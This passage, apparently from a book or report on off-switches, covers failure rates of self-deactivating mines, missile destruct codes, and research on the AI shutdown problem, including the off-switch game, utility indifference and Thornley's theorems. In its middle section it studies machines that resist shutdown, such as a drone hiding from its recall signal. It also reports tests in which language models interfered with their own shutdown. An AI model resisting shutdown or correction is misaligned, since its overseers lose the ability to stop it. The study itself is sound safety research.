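Adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly helps, because a common cause would still disable all three once in 1,000 uses. The third channel almost eliminates only the failures that occur when separate faults happen to coincide. Halving the share of failures with a common cause, from 10 to 5 per cent, would improve the original pair to about 1 failure in 1,700 uses. A designer with money for one improvement should therefore usually make the existing channels less alike before adding another.

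The South African inquiry found a common cause of this kind. The army had 48 guns of the type that killed the soldiers at Lohatla, and investigators found sheared pins in ten of them. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the minister said the manufacturer hadn't reported it. The army could therefore have learned something about all its guns by inspecting one. For the same reason, a second pin of the same design would have added little protection, whereas the end-stops that Young described would have worked differently.

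A single attack can damage a weapon's radio, kill the person who knows the recall code, and leave headquarters too busy to notice that one bomber hasn't answered. The five steps are therefore likely to fail together in war, and failure rates from peacetime tests will be too low.

### Mines that have to stop themselves

Since an army can't send a simple mine a signal to stop, international law requires some mines to shut themselves off. With a built-in timer, nobody has to notice a problem or send a command, so only the mechanism in the mine has to work. But the owner loses the weapon when the timer runs out, even if the war is still going on.

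The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines was an early attempt to require fail-safe weapons, which become harmless when their users lose control of them. It forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Moored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss.

The convention had large gaps. A country without suitable mines only had to undertake to convert its stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules apply in a war only if every country fighting in it has joined the convention. According to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It has shaped customary law, but it does not cover modern influence mines, which can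 detect a ship without touching it.

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, limits how often the off-switches in land mines may fail. Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must have a self-destruct mechanism, and no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. They must also have a backup called self-deactivation, in which an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, except inside areas that they mark, fence and monitor.

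Out of 10,000 activated mines, a compliant design may leave up to 1,000 that haven't destroyed themselves after 30 days, and up to 10 that still work as mines after 120 days. If all 1,000 of those failures occur, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them, so it can fail at most once in 100 times. Defects that disable both mechanisms make that harder to achieve. If one mine in 200 has such a defect, 50 of the 10,000 stay live, five times the limit. Using a battery as the backup helps, because a battery runs down even if everything else in the mine has broken.

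The protocol also makes an exception for an army that loses its fenced minefield to an enemy attack. If complying is no longer feasible, the army doesn't have to maintain the fences or clear the mines until it regains the area. Mines inside a fenced area don't need a self-destruct mechanism, so the exception covers mines that have no off-switch and that their owner can no longer reach.

The 1991 Gulf War, five years before the amended protocol, provides some evidence of how such devices perform in the field. According to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon claimed that the self-destruct mechanism was 99.99 per cent reliable, which would have left about 12 duds. A contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977, or 1.7 per cent of that total.

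The Department of Defense replied that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. For example, the contractor claimed to have found 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, but US forces had fired only 432 of that type. This is a fair objection, and GAO never resolved the discrepancy. But removing all 746 still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the predicted number. GAO noted that the Pentagon had no alternative figures, and that the Pentagon's own program manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and thought its records were accurate. US forces may also have used many thousands more mines than they recorded, which would make the failure rate lower.

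The contractor's count is less surprising given the Army's own field manual, which puts the failure rate for self-destruction at 2 to 5 per cent, or about 2,400 to 5,900 duds among 118,000 mines. The Pentagon supported its much better figure with proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines, none of which remained live afterwards. Definitions may explain some of the difference, since a mine can fail to destroy itself and still no longer be live. Terrain may explain the rest, because much of Kuwait is sand and, according to Army manuals, these mines are less reliable on sand, snow and slopes.

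The mines may have met the standard that the protocol later set. Its ten per cent limit would have allowed 11,800 duds among the 118,000 mines, far more than the 1,977 the contractor found, although the other sectors and Iraq must have held more. The 120-day limit would have allowed 118 live mines, and nobody knows how many of the 1,977 were still live. The contractor's staff treated them all as hazardous. More than a year after the war, they saw what they took to be mines exploding with nobody near them, and they suspected that the desert heat had set them off.

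Later tests had mixed results. In 2000 an Army study found that one type of anti-tank mine had a dud rate of more than 7 per cent with a short timer and more than 10 per cent with a long one. All US self-destructing mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, and GAO pointed out that they could therefore all fail in similar ways.

### How much accident can explain

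The more weapons there are, the more likely it is that at least one off-switch will fail. If one switch in 10,000 fails, a failure would be a freak event for the owner of a single weapon, but the owner of 100,000 should expect ten. Even a small fleet can carry a substantial risk if the failure rate is higher. If each of the 34 bombers in *Dr. Strangelove* had a 1 per cent chance of losing its radio, there would be a 29 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁴) that at least one would miss the recall, so what happens to Kong's bomber doesn't require an extraordinary coincidence.

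The faster a weapon does harm, the fewer chances its operators have to shut it off. The Fire Scout's operators had half an hour, long enough to switch to another ground station. If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that three attempts all fail is one in 1,000. At Lohatla the soldiers didn't have time for even one attempt. Armies automate weapons such as the Patriot partly to make them faster, which leaves the crew less time to catch a mistake. Lack of time also makes false alarms in nuclear warning systems so dangerous.

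An owner who loses contact with a weapon may have plenty of time but no effective way to use it. If the receiver is dead, repeating the shutdown command won't help. Extra time helps only if the owner can try a different method, such as another transmitter or an interceptor. Even then, it may not help if the machine has a goal that favours continuing to operate.

Accident is therefore a good explanation for a weapon that briefly runs out of control, or for a few live mines among many thousands of dead ones, but a weaker one for a single machine that keeps running for years while its owners try to stop it. They could send engineers to repair the switch or cut the power, and every method they tried would have to fail. That is unlikely while the owners are alive and can reach the machine, but much more likely after a nuclear war.

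The Hellcat ran out of fuel and the gun at Lohatla stopped firing, and most people nearby survived. But a doomsday machine only has to go off once, so an off-switch that failed for a few seconds at the wrong moment would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

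## Machines that have a reason to keep running

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the same year as Kahn's book, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people may be unable to stop a machine in time even though they made it. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. If a machine works faster than its owners can follow, they may not find out that they should turn it off until it has finished. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

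Wiener thought that learning machines might well be used to program the push of the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country didn't survive. He concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", we had better be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want.

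The bottle factory's off-switch works, and the factory doesn't resist its owner, who uses the switch too late. But a machine that pursues a goal and can predict how a shutdown would affect that goal may try to prevent the shutdown.

### Why almost any goal counts against shutdown

Suppose a robot's goal is to fetch coffee. It would succeed 95 per cent of the time if nobody interfered, but there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so its chance of success is 76 per cent (0.95 × 0.8). If it can disable its switch first, and the delay lowers its chance only from 95 to 94 per cent, disabling the switch is the better plan. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's summary of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and traces the argument to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

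The robot needs to compare plans by how well they serve its goal, represent the possibility of a shutdown, and have some means of preventing one. It doesn't need a survival instinct or a fear of death. (To say that a machine "prefers" a plan is shorthand for this sort of selection.) Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which has no representation of being shut down and couldn't prevent it. Landmines and anti-aircraft guns don't compare plans, so this explanation doesn't fit them. It would better fit a drone that plans its own route and has learned that it completes more missions when it flies behind hills, where the recall signal can't reach it.

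Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out a gap in this argument. A machine may have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want, and survival can serve one goal without serving all of them taken together. Thorstad adds that an argument about human extinction has to cover the cases in which continuing to run would be catastrophic, and a catastrophe would get in the way of most goals. This is reassuring about a coffee robot, but less so about a weapon, which may have been built to cause the catastrophe.

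Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to close the gap by counting goals. As Thorstad describes it, their model assumes that training determines a machine's behavior only in situations it encountered during training, and that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state the machine could keep returning to produces another, equally likely goal. This second goal favors continuing to run, provided the machine cares enough about the future. With nine such states, shutdown would be best for at most about one goal in ten.

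Thorstad objects that goals aren't equally likely. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that knowing what a machine would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has. On this view, the proportion of possible goals that favour survival matters less than which goals builders produce.

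### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a machine's goal could give it a reason to keep its off-switch. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know U for certain. It moves first and has three choices.

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a value of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.
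- It can defer, by telling her what it proposes to do and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, while the human knows which it is.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad.

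The robot therefore does best by deferring. In general, its incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U. In the example, Δ = 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns about U from her decision without giving anything up, and such information can't make its choice worse on average.

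This works only because her decision depends on U. If lightning shut the robot down 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting for the lightning would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

### What certainty and human error do to the incentive

People make mistakes too. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

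0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

This falls from 6 to 4.6 if she is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and to zero if she is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
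|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When it can no longer rely on the human, a robot that is 60 per cent confident switches itself off, which is fairly harmless, but one that is 90 per cent confident goes ahead without her. A robot that is 100 per cent confident gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and if there is any chance that she will make a mistake, it does better to bypass her.

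A weapon with a fixed target list is in the bottom row. If its objective treats the destruction of each target as certainly worth 10, a recall order can't be evidence that the target was a mistake, and obeying it only loses 10. But the paper adds in a footnote that a machine can have exact information about what a person values and still be wrong about other facts. A drone may be certain that it should destroy a barracks but uncertain whether the building in front of it is still one, in which case a recall order is useful evidence.

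The flat error rate is a simplification. In the paper's own model, people err more often when less is at stake, but the trade-off is the same. The paper illustrates excessive deference with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proves that if the human is only partly rational, a robot that learns her preferences will keep its switch only if it is uncertain about them. As the table shows, this uncertainty may not be enough.

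The result also depends on the robot having no source of information except the human. If the robot could find out for itself whether the action was good, it could disable the switch, investigate, and act only if the action was good. That would be worth 6, as much as deferring to a perfect human and more than deferring to one who errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasizes it, describing deference as "hostage to the information architecture". A reconnaissance drone that could see more than its operator would have this sort of reason to ignore him.

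### Indifference and its side effects

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already argued that uncertainty might not be enough. It describes a hypothetical system that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. The system would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its programmers made their mistake in specifying how it should learn what people want, and the system has no uncertainty about that specification.

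A machine is corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. It must let them alter it or shut it down, must not deceive or manipulate them, should repair a broken off-switch or at least report it, and must preserve their ability to shut it down even if it rewrites itself or builds other machines. The shutdown problem is the smaller problem of building a machine that stops when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job.

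Designers could reward the machine for shutting down when told to, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose the machine expects to score 100 by working and 40 by shutting down, and its programmers are as likely as not to press the button. If it leaves the button alone, it scores 70 on average (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40). If it can guarantee that nobody presses the button by giving up 10 points, it scores 90, so it interferes. If the reward for shutdown is raised to 150, the machine averages 125 by leaving the button alone but scores 150 by getting somebody to press it. It may then do something alarming so that its programmers will switch it off.

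A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but the right figure changes as the machine's prospects do. Soares and colleagues therefore examine Stuart Armstrong's earlier proposal, utility indifference, which continually adjusts the reward so that the machine expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. The machine shuts down when told to, and it won't give up any of its score, however little, to make a press more or less likely.

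Unfortunately, it won't make any effort to keep its off-switch useful either. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't take the time to make the machinery obey the button, because the adjustment makes up for whatever it would lose if a shutdown failed. Likewise, an indifferent machine in Major Kong's bomber would not spend a minute repairing the radio if its only use was to receive a recall.

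The adjustment also causes the machine to plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average score in those cases is 10. The adjustment gives the machine the same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. It is harmless with a coin, but a machine that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that somebody would press it.

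They also rejected simply adding penalties for resistance and deception, because a machine with a reason to resist would look for ways to do so that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

### Thornley's theorems and a proposal

Thornley tried to establish exactly which features of a machine lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. The machine he considered can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. He proved three theorems, each of which depends on stated conditions.

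The first links preferences to actions. If the machine prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to cause one. This assumes, among other things, that the machine looks at least one step ahead, that it prefers a higher chance of getting the outcome it prefers, and that it has no preference against tampering with the button as such.

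The second shows why a useful machine will usually have such a preference. A machine that discovers facts, and prefers to discover more of them, might find anywhere from zero to five in either a short life or a long one. That gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the machine has consistent preferences and, for any two options, either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, it can be indifferent in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30, it has a reason to lengthen or shorten its life.

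The third is about patience. Suppose the machine prefers four facts today and seven tomorrow to five on both days, and prefers five on both days to five today followed by a shutdown. Then it must also prefer four today and seven tomorrow to five today followed by a shutdown. It will give up a fact now to avoid a later shutdown, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. That is awkward because patience is part of what makes a machine useful.

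*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the assumption that the machine can compare everything, and suggests training machines to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such a machine would prefer five facts to four when both lives are equally long, but would have no preference between a short life and a long one, even if the long one contained more facts. This lack of preference is different from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra pound, but someone who can't rank them may still be unable to after one offers a pound more. The hope, as *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains, is that the machine will have no reason to spend resources on changing how long it runs, and so no reason to spend them on resisting shutdown.

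Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents this way in 2026, on small grids where they collected coins. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. He objects that choosing this way reduces their reward. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long one yields 100. An agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100. Cullen's group recognised the problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that such a machine treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. That would be a problem in a weapon, which might prepare seriously for the one case in a million in which the recall fails.

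Other recent proposals change the machine's goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, no machine maximising a single reward can satisfy all five of Soares's criteria in every setting. It instead uses several rewards in strict order, with safety ahead of the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this kind of strict ranking, in which no amount of a lesser good makes up for losing a greater one, with the ideas of Hadfield-Menell and Thornley. In *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown the machine's goal, and argue that they can keep it from manipulating people into pressing the button.

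Thorstad thinks the theorems make the problem look harder than it is. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to, because the order changes what the dog prefers. An order to stop is also evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. Thornley had considered training machines to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, but doubted that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that a machine can be far from perfectly obedient and still avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

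In recent tests, some leading language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behavior but did not always eliminate it. Some researchers see this as an early sign of a serious problem. Thorstad argues that it is weak evidence about machines that could cause a catastrophe, because the test tasks were harmless and the behavior disappeared under clearer instructions.

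### Corrigible or committed

All these proposals assume that a machine's owner should have final control over it. The builder of a retaliation machine wants the owner to lack that control, because a threat to retaliate is less believable if the owner can withdraw it after the attack.

Suppose the off-switch game is played after an attack, and the survivors, like the president Kahn imagined, see no point in revenge, which would be worth −20 to them. A machine designed to do what was best for them would defer, and they would switch it off. An enemy who understood the machine would expect this. To make the threat work, its builders would have to program it to treat retaliation as certainly worth +10, whatever anyone said later, as in the bottom row of the table. Deterrence would therefore require the certainty that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat as a design error.

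The same goes for most of the corrigibility criteria. A corrigible machine repairs its off-switch, but the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* explodes if anyone tries to disarm it. A corrigible machine also preserves its owner's ability to correct it in future, which a committed owner is trying to give up. Thornley mentions in a footnote that if people's wants changed, a shutdown button would let them replace their old machines with ones that serve their new wants, but a retaliation machine has to keep serving the old ones.

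A weapon doesn't have to be intelligent to go off after its owner has changed his mind. A bomb wired to a sensor will do so as reliably as a machine that has calculated the value of ignoring him, and it won't look for new ways to outwit him. A goal-directed machine is therefore an unnecessary risk for someone who only wants to commit himself to retaliating. He might still need one if retaliation required judgment, such as finding targets that had moved, and he would then be deliberately building a capable machine that resisted correction.

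A compromise would be to let the owner fix faults and change the target list in peacetime, and make the machine impossible to alter or shut off once an attack began. But the machine would have to determine when to stop accepting his commands, and a false trigger would lock him out just when he most needed to correct the mistake.

A machine that could be switched off until the first explosion might have saved the world in *Dr. Strangelove*, because the American president telephones the Soviet premier while Major Kong's bomber is still in the air. But the premier would have had to disarm his deterrent on the president's word while American bombers approached, and a president planning a real attack would have made the same phone call.

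## Leaving out the switch so that an enemy cannot use it

When the US Air Force tests a Minuteman III, its land-based intercontinental missile, it can destroy the missile in flight. Each booster stage carries an explosive charge along its side. If the missile veers off course while its engines are burning, a safety officer on the ground sends a radio command, the charge splits the stage open, and the missile falls into the Pacific. Minutemen with nuclear warheads carry no such charges. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) explains that the destruct code might leak and an enemy could then use it.

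The Air Force therefore knows how to build this off-switch and deliberately leaves it out. Its motive differs from Dr. Strangelove's, although both lead to a weapon that nobody can stop. If an engineer offered a switch that no enemy could ever operate, a builder who worried only about security would install it. Strangelove would still refuse, because he wants to stop the owner from changing his mind.

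### The case against a destruct command

General Thomas Power led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, during the Cuban missile crisis. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes his warning, taken from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let "knowledge agents" turn the weapon into a dud. Schlosser writes that SAC refused to equip operational missiles with the destruct mechanism used on test missiles because the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the operational missiles in flight.

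An enemy with the destruct codes could destroy all the missiles using only a transmitter. Shooting down several hundred missiles would take at least as many interceptors, and most of them would have to hit. Decades later, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that both the Air Force and the Navy still thought destruct mechanisms would make missiles in flight vulnerable to an adversary.

The Air Force was more willing to consider locks that work before launch. In 1961 it asked a committee under the engineer James Fletcher to examine the new Minuteman missile. The *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) recommended a system that would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived over a separate communications network. It also called for codes at each silo that would erase themselves if anyone opened the critical equipment, and a barrier to keep the two launch officers from seeing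 each other during a launch. The committee thought the designers could have adopted all its safety features two or three years earlier.

An enemy can also exploit a lock, by blocking the order that opens it. But while the missile is still in its silo, its owner can repair the line or send the order again by another route, whereas a missile blown up in flight is lost.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they order its use, and never to work otherwise. Many precautions that help with one aim hurt the other. If a warhead needs a code, a thief can't use it, but neither can a legitimate crew that hasn't received the code. If several bunkers can launch the same missile, an enemy can't stop the launch by destroying one of them, but more people could launch it without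 permission.

The two aims also call for different kinds of engineering. According to a Department of Defense handbook, safety is about how things fail, while reliability is about what must work. An engineer can make a missile very reliable without making it any safer.

In *Right of Launch*, Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) describe how an American president who orders a small nuclear strike might release a universal unlock code at the same time, for fear of losing contact with his forces later. The code lets every missile and submarine crew fire all its weapons. If the fighting then pauses, he can't simply take the code back, because new codes have to be physically carried to each base. Changing them there often takes a full day, and some submarines may need days or weeks to return to port. Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can offer both the flexibility that war requires and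 complete protection from unauthorised launch.

A destruct command adds a second chance to stop a weapon that should never have been launched, after the locks have failed or somebody has opened them. It also adds a way for the weapon to fail when it is needed. Whether this is a good trade depends on how safe the command is from the enemy.

### Frankel's design

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" a weapon involved in an accidental or unauthorised launch. But Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that the US government had never deployed anything that could do this to a missile in flight. Frankel set out to show that the government could deploy such a system.

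In his system, radars, sensors near the silos and early-warning satellites would report every launch to a control centre. Only people with the authority to order a launch could decide that one was unauthorised. If they wanted to abort it, the centre would send a code by satellite to a receiver on the re-entry vehicle, the part of the missile that carries the warhead.

The radio equipment would be quite ordinary. Frankel allowed for 50 different codes of 32 binary digits, each sent six times, for a total of 9,600 digits. He left long gaps between messages, so the system would transmit for only one minute in ten, at 160 digits a second. A satellite in a high orbit could do this with a dish 40 centimetres wide and about 12 watts of power. The main expense would be launching satellites and modifying the re-entry vehicles.

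Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest way to make it harmless, but the target country would have no reason to believe it had been disarmed and might fire back. Frankel therefore wanted that country to be able to see the destruction. Radar would detect a conventional explosion, but somebody could fake one and leave the warhead intact. A very small nuclear explosion far above the Earth would give off X-rays that satellites could detect, and would be much harder to fake. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an empty stretch of ocean and climb until everyone could see it.

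Frankel also considered how an enemy might misuse the system by guessing the code. A 32-digit binary code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the receiver would accept only a limited number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of a correct guess is about one in 43 million. Even if an enemy made 100 attempts against each of 1,000 missiles, the chance of destroying a single missile would be only about one in 43,000.

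An enemy could also try to intercept the code. The owner would have to change it from time to time, and the missile and the control centre would need to agree on the new one. Frankel proposed disguising it with a secret random number, or key, that both ends already had. Suppose the new code is 011010 and the key is 110110. Equipment at the missile compares the two, writes 1 wherever the digits match and 0 wherever they differ, and sends the result, 010011. The centre does the same with this result and its own copy of the key, which recovers 011010. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the code, because every possible code could have produced the same message with a different key. This works only if each key is random, secret and never reused.

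Frankel worried most about espionage. A spy at a central headquarters might steal many more codes than a spy at one missile field, who could get those for only a small part of the arsenal. Frankel suggested dividing the codes among separate centres, or splitting each code so that a thief would have to steal from several places to get all of it. He admitted that none of this could reduce the risk to zero. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to two presidents, told him that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk."

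Frankel's answer was a second code, the disable code, which would permanently turn off the destruct receiver. In peacetime and during a crisis, the owner could destroy any missile in flight. Once leaders had made a final decision to attack, they would send the disable code, and after that neither they nor the enemy could stop the missiles.

Frankel suggested keeping the codes that disable a missile's destruct receiver high in the chain of command, even when lower commanders could launch. The control centre could then still destroy a missile launched through a misunderstanding. This arrangement works least well after a decapitating strike. If an attack killed everyone who held the disable codes, surviving officers might launch missiles with their destruct receivers still on, and an enemy with stolen destruct codes could stop the retaliation. Giving the disable codes to more officers would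 reduce that risk, but it would also make it easier for one of them to launch a missile that nobody could stop.

Nobody adopted the proposal, and there is little sign that the government studied it closely. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors, and asked Bundy and former secretaries of defence such as Robert McNamara, but found no official study of destroying nuclear missiles after launch. The services' public objection was that an enemy might exploit the switch. Retired submarine commanders also told Frankel that the switch would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They still somewhat preferred it to locks on their missiles if they had to choose, presumably because a lock could prevent a captain from firing, whereas a destruct command would take effect only after launch.

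### When the switch is worth having

The case for a destruct switch depends heavily on keeping its codes secret. To take invented numbers, suppose that over ten years there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unauthorised launch, and that a destruct command would stop it 90 per cent of the time. The switch then has a 9 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an enemy has stolen the codes, and a separate 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war in which the owner launches his missiles deliberately. The chance that the enemy disables an authorised launch is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. On these figures, the switch is nine times as likely to stop an unauthorised launch as to let an enemy stop an authorised one.

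But an enemy who knows he can disarm the other side has more reason to attack. Suppose the stolen codes raise the chance that he starts a war from 1 to 20 per cent. The switch then adds 0.01 × 0.19, or 19 in 10,000, to the chance of war. That is about twice the chance that it stops an unauthorised launch.

| Chance that the enemy has the codes | Authorised launch disabled, if war stays equally likely | Extra chance of war, if the codes tempt him to attack |
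|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 in 10,000 | 190 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 19 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 in 10,000 | 0.19 in 10,000 |

If an unauthorised launch and a war are equally bad, the switch is worth having only when the chance of the codes being stolen is below about 1 in 200. A single stray missile would probably do less harm than a war, so the chance of theft would have to be even lower, but the missile might also start a war. An enemy who had stolen the codes for only a few missiles would be less tempted to attack, which is a good argument for Frankel's separate centres.

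The owner can't measure the chance of theft, since a good spy leaves no trace. Von Hippel writes that designers could make a leak almost infinitely unlikely. That is plausible if the enemy has to guess the number, but it is harder to be so confident about spies and software. Borja (2020) quotes a 2018 GAO report, which found that testers using fairly simple tools took control of new American weapon systems and went largely undetected. A receiver that accepts only one number is far simpler than a modern weapon system and should be easier to protect, but the generals have some reason to doubt an engineer who says that nobody will get in.

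### Launches that somebody did authorise

Sam Nunn, a former US senator, revived the idea in 2001. Cole (2001) reported in *Strategic Weapons* that Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to put self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles, so that a government could stop a launch by a renegade colonel or terrorists. Nunn argued that this would be cheaper than missile defence and would protect people better from accidental and unauthorised launches. However, a renegade colonel might be able to remove the device before launch if he had enough time alone with the missile.

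In 2024, Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and the head of a technology company, proposed that Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman missile, include a way to disarm its warheads in flight. They argued that encryption and radio technology had improved greatly since the services first refused. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for about five minutes, and it then coasts for 20 to 25 minutes. The owner could reach it by radio throughout that time. During re-entry, a layer of hot, electrically charged gas blocks the signal, leaving perhaps a few seconds of contact before detonation.

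They suggested programming the codes into the missile immediately before launch, so that an enemy could not get them. This would help most if a president ordered a launch and then discovered it was a mistake. It might help less against a rogue crew, who could program in a code that nobody in Washington knew.

This difference between mistaken and unauthorised launches led to an argument in *Arms Control Today* the same year. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, had written that there was "not a single system" for dealing with a mistaken or unauthorised launch of an American land-based missile. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, replied that there were many. Each launch centre that can fire a missile can also send an order inhibiting the launch, and the Air Force uses manual locks and safing pins and runs studies in which its own staff look for ways to launch a missile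 without permission.

In *The Author Responds* (von Hippel, 2024), he answered that his article was about launches that a president authorises by mistake. The United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them. A president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch, and the warning could be false.

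Costlow was right about the sentence he attacked, which did mention unauthorised launches. But his safeguards all work before launch, so they could not stop a missile that a crew had fired on a valid order. Only a destruct command could do that, and Frankel estimated that it would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real.

Those minutes may make a president more willing to order a launch, because he thinks he can cancel it. The other side will see the missiles coming without knowing whether he will cancel, and might fire back before he does. Frankel thought it unrealistic that a president would "play chicken" in this way. He also argued that the extra time would strengthen deterrence by making the threat to launch on warning more believable. But the threat would be more believable because a president would be more likely to carry it out.

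The official position has barely changed. Operational American missiles had no destruct command in 2024, and the Air Force planned to keep the option of launching under attack when Sentinel replaced the Minuteman. Congress did require an independent "fail-safe" review of the country's nuclear systems. According to NTI, a nonprofit that Nunn co-founded, the review was meant to help prevent accidental, mistaken and unauthorised use.

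### Drones that lose their signal

A missile in flight doesn't need signals from its owner, so an enemy who wants to misuse its destruct command has to forge a message. A remotely piloted drone needs a constant exchange of messages, so an enemy can interfere with it without knowing any codes, by jamming the radio link, or drowning it out with noise.

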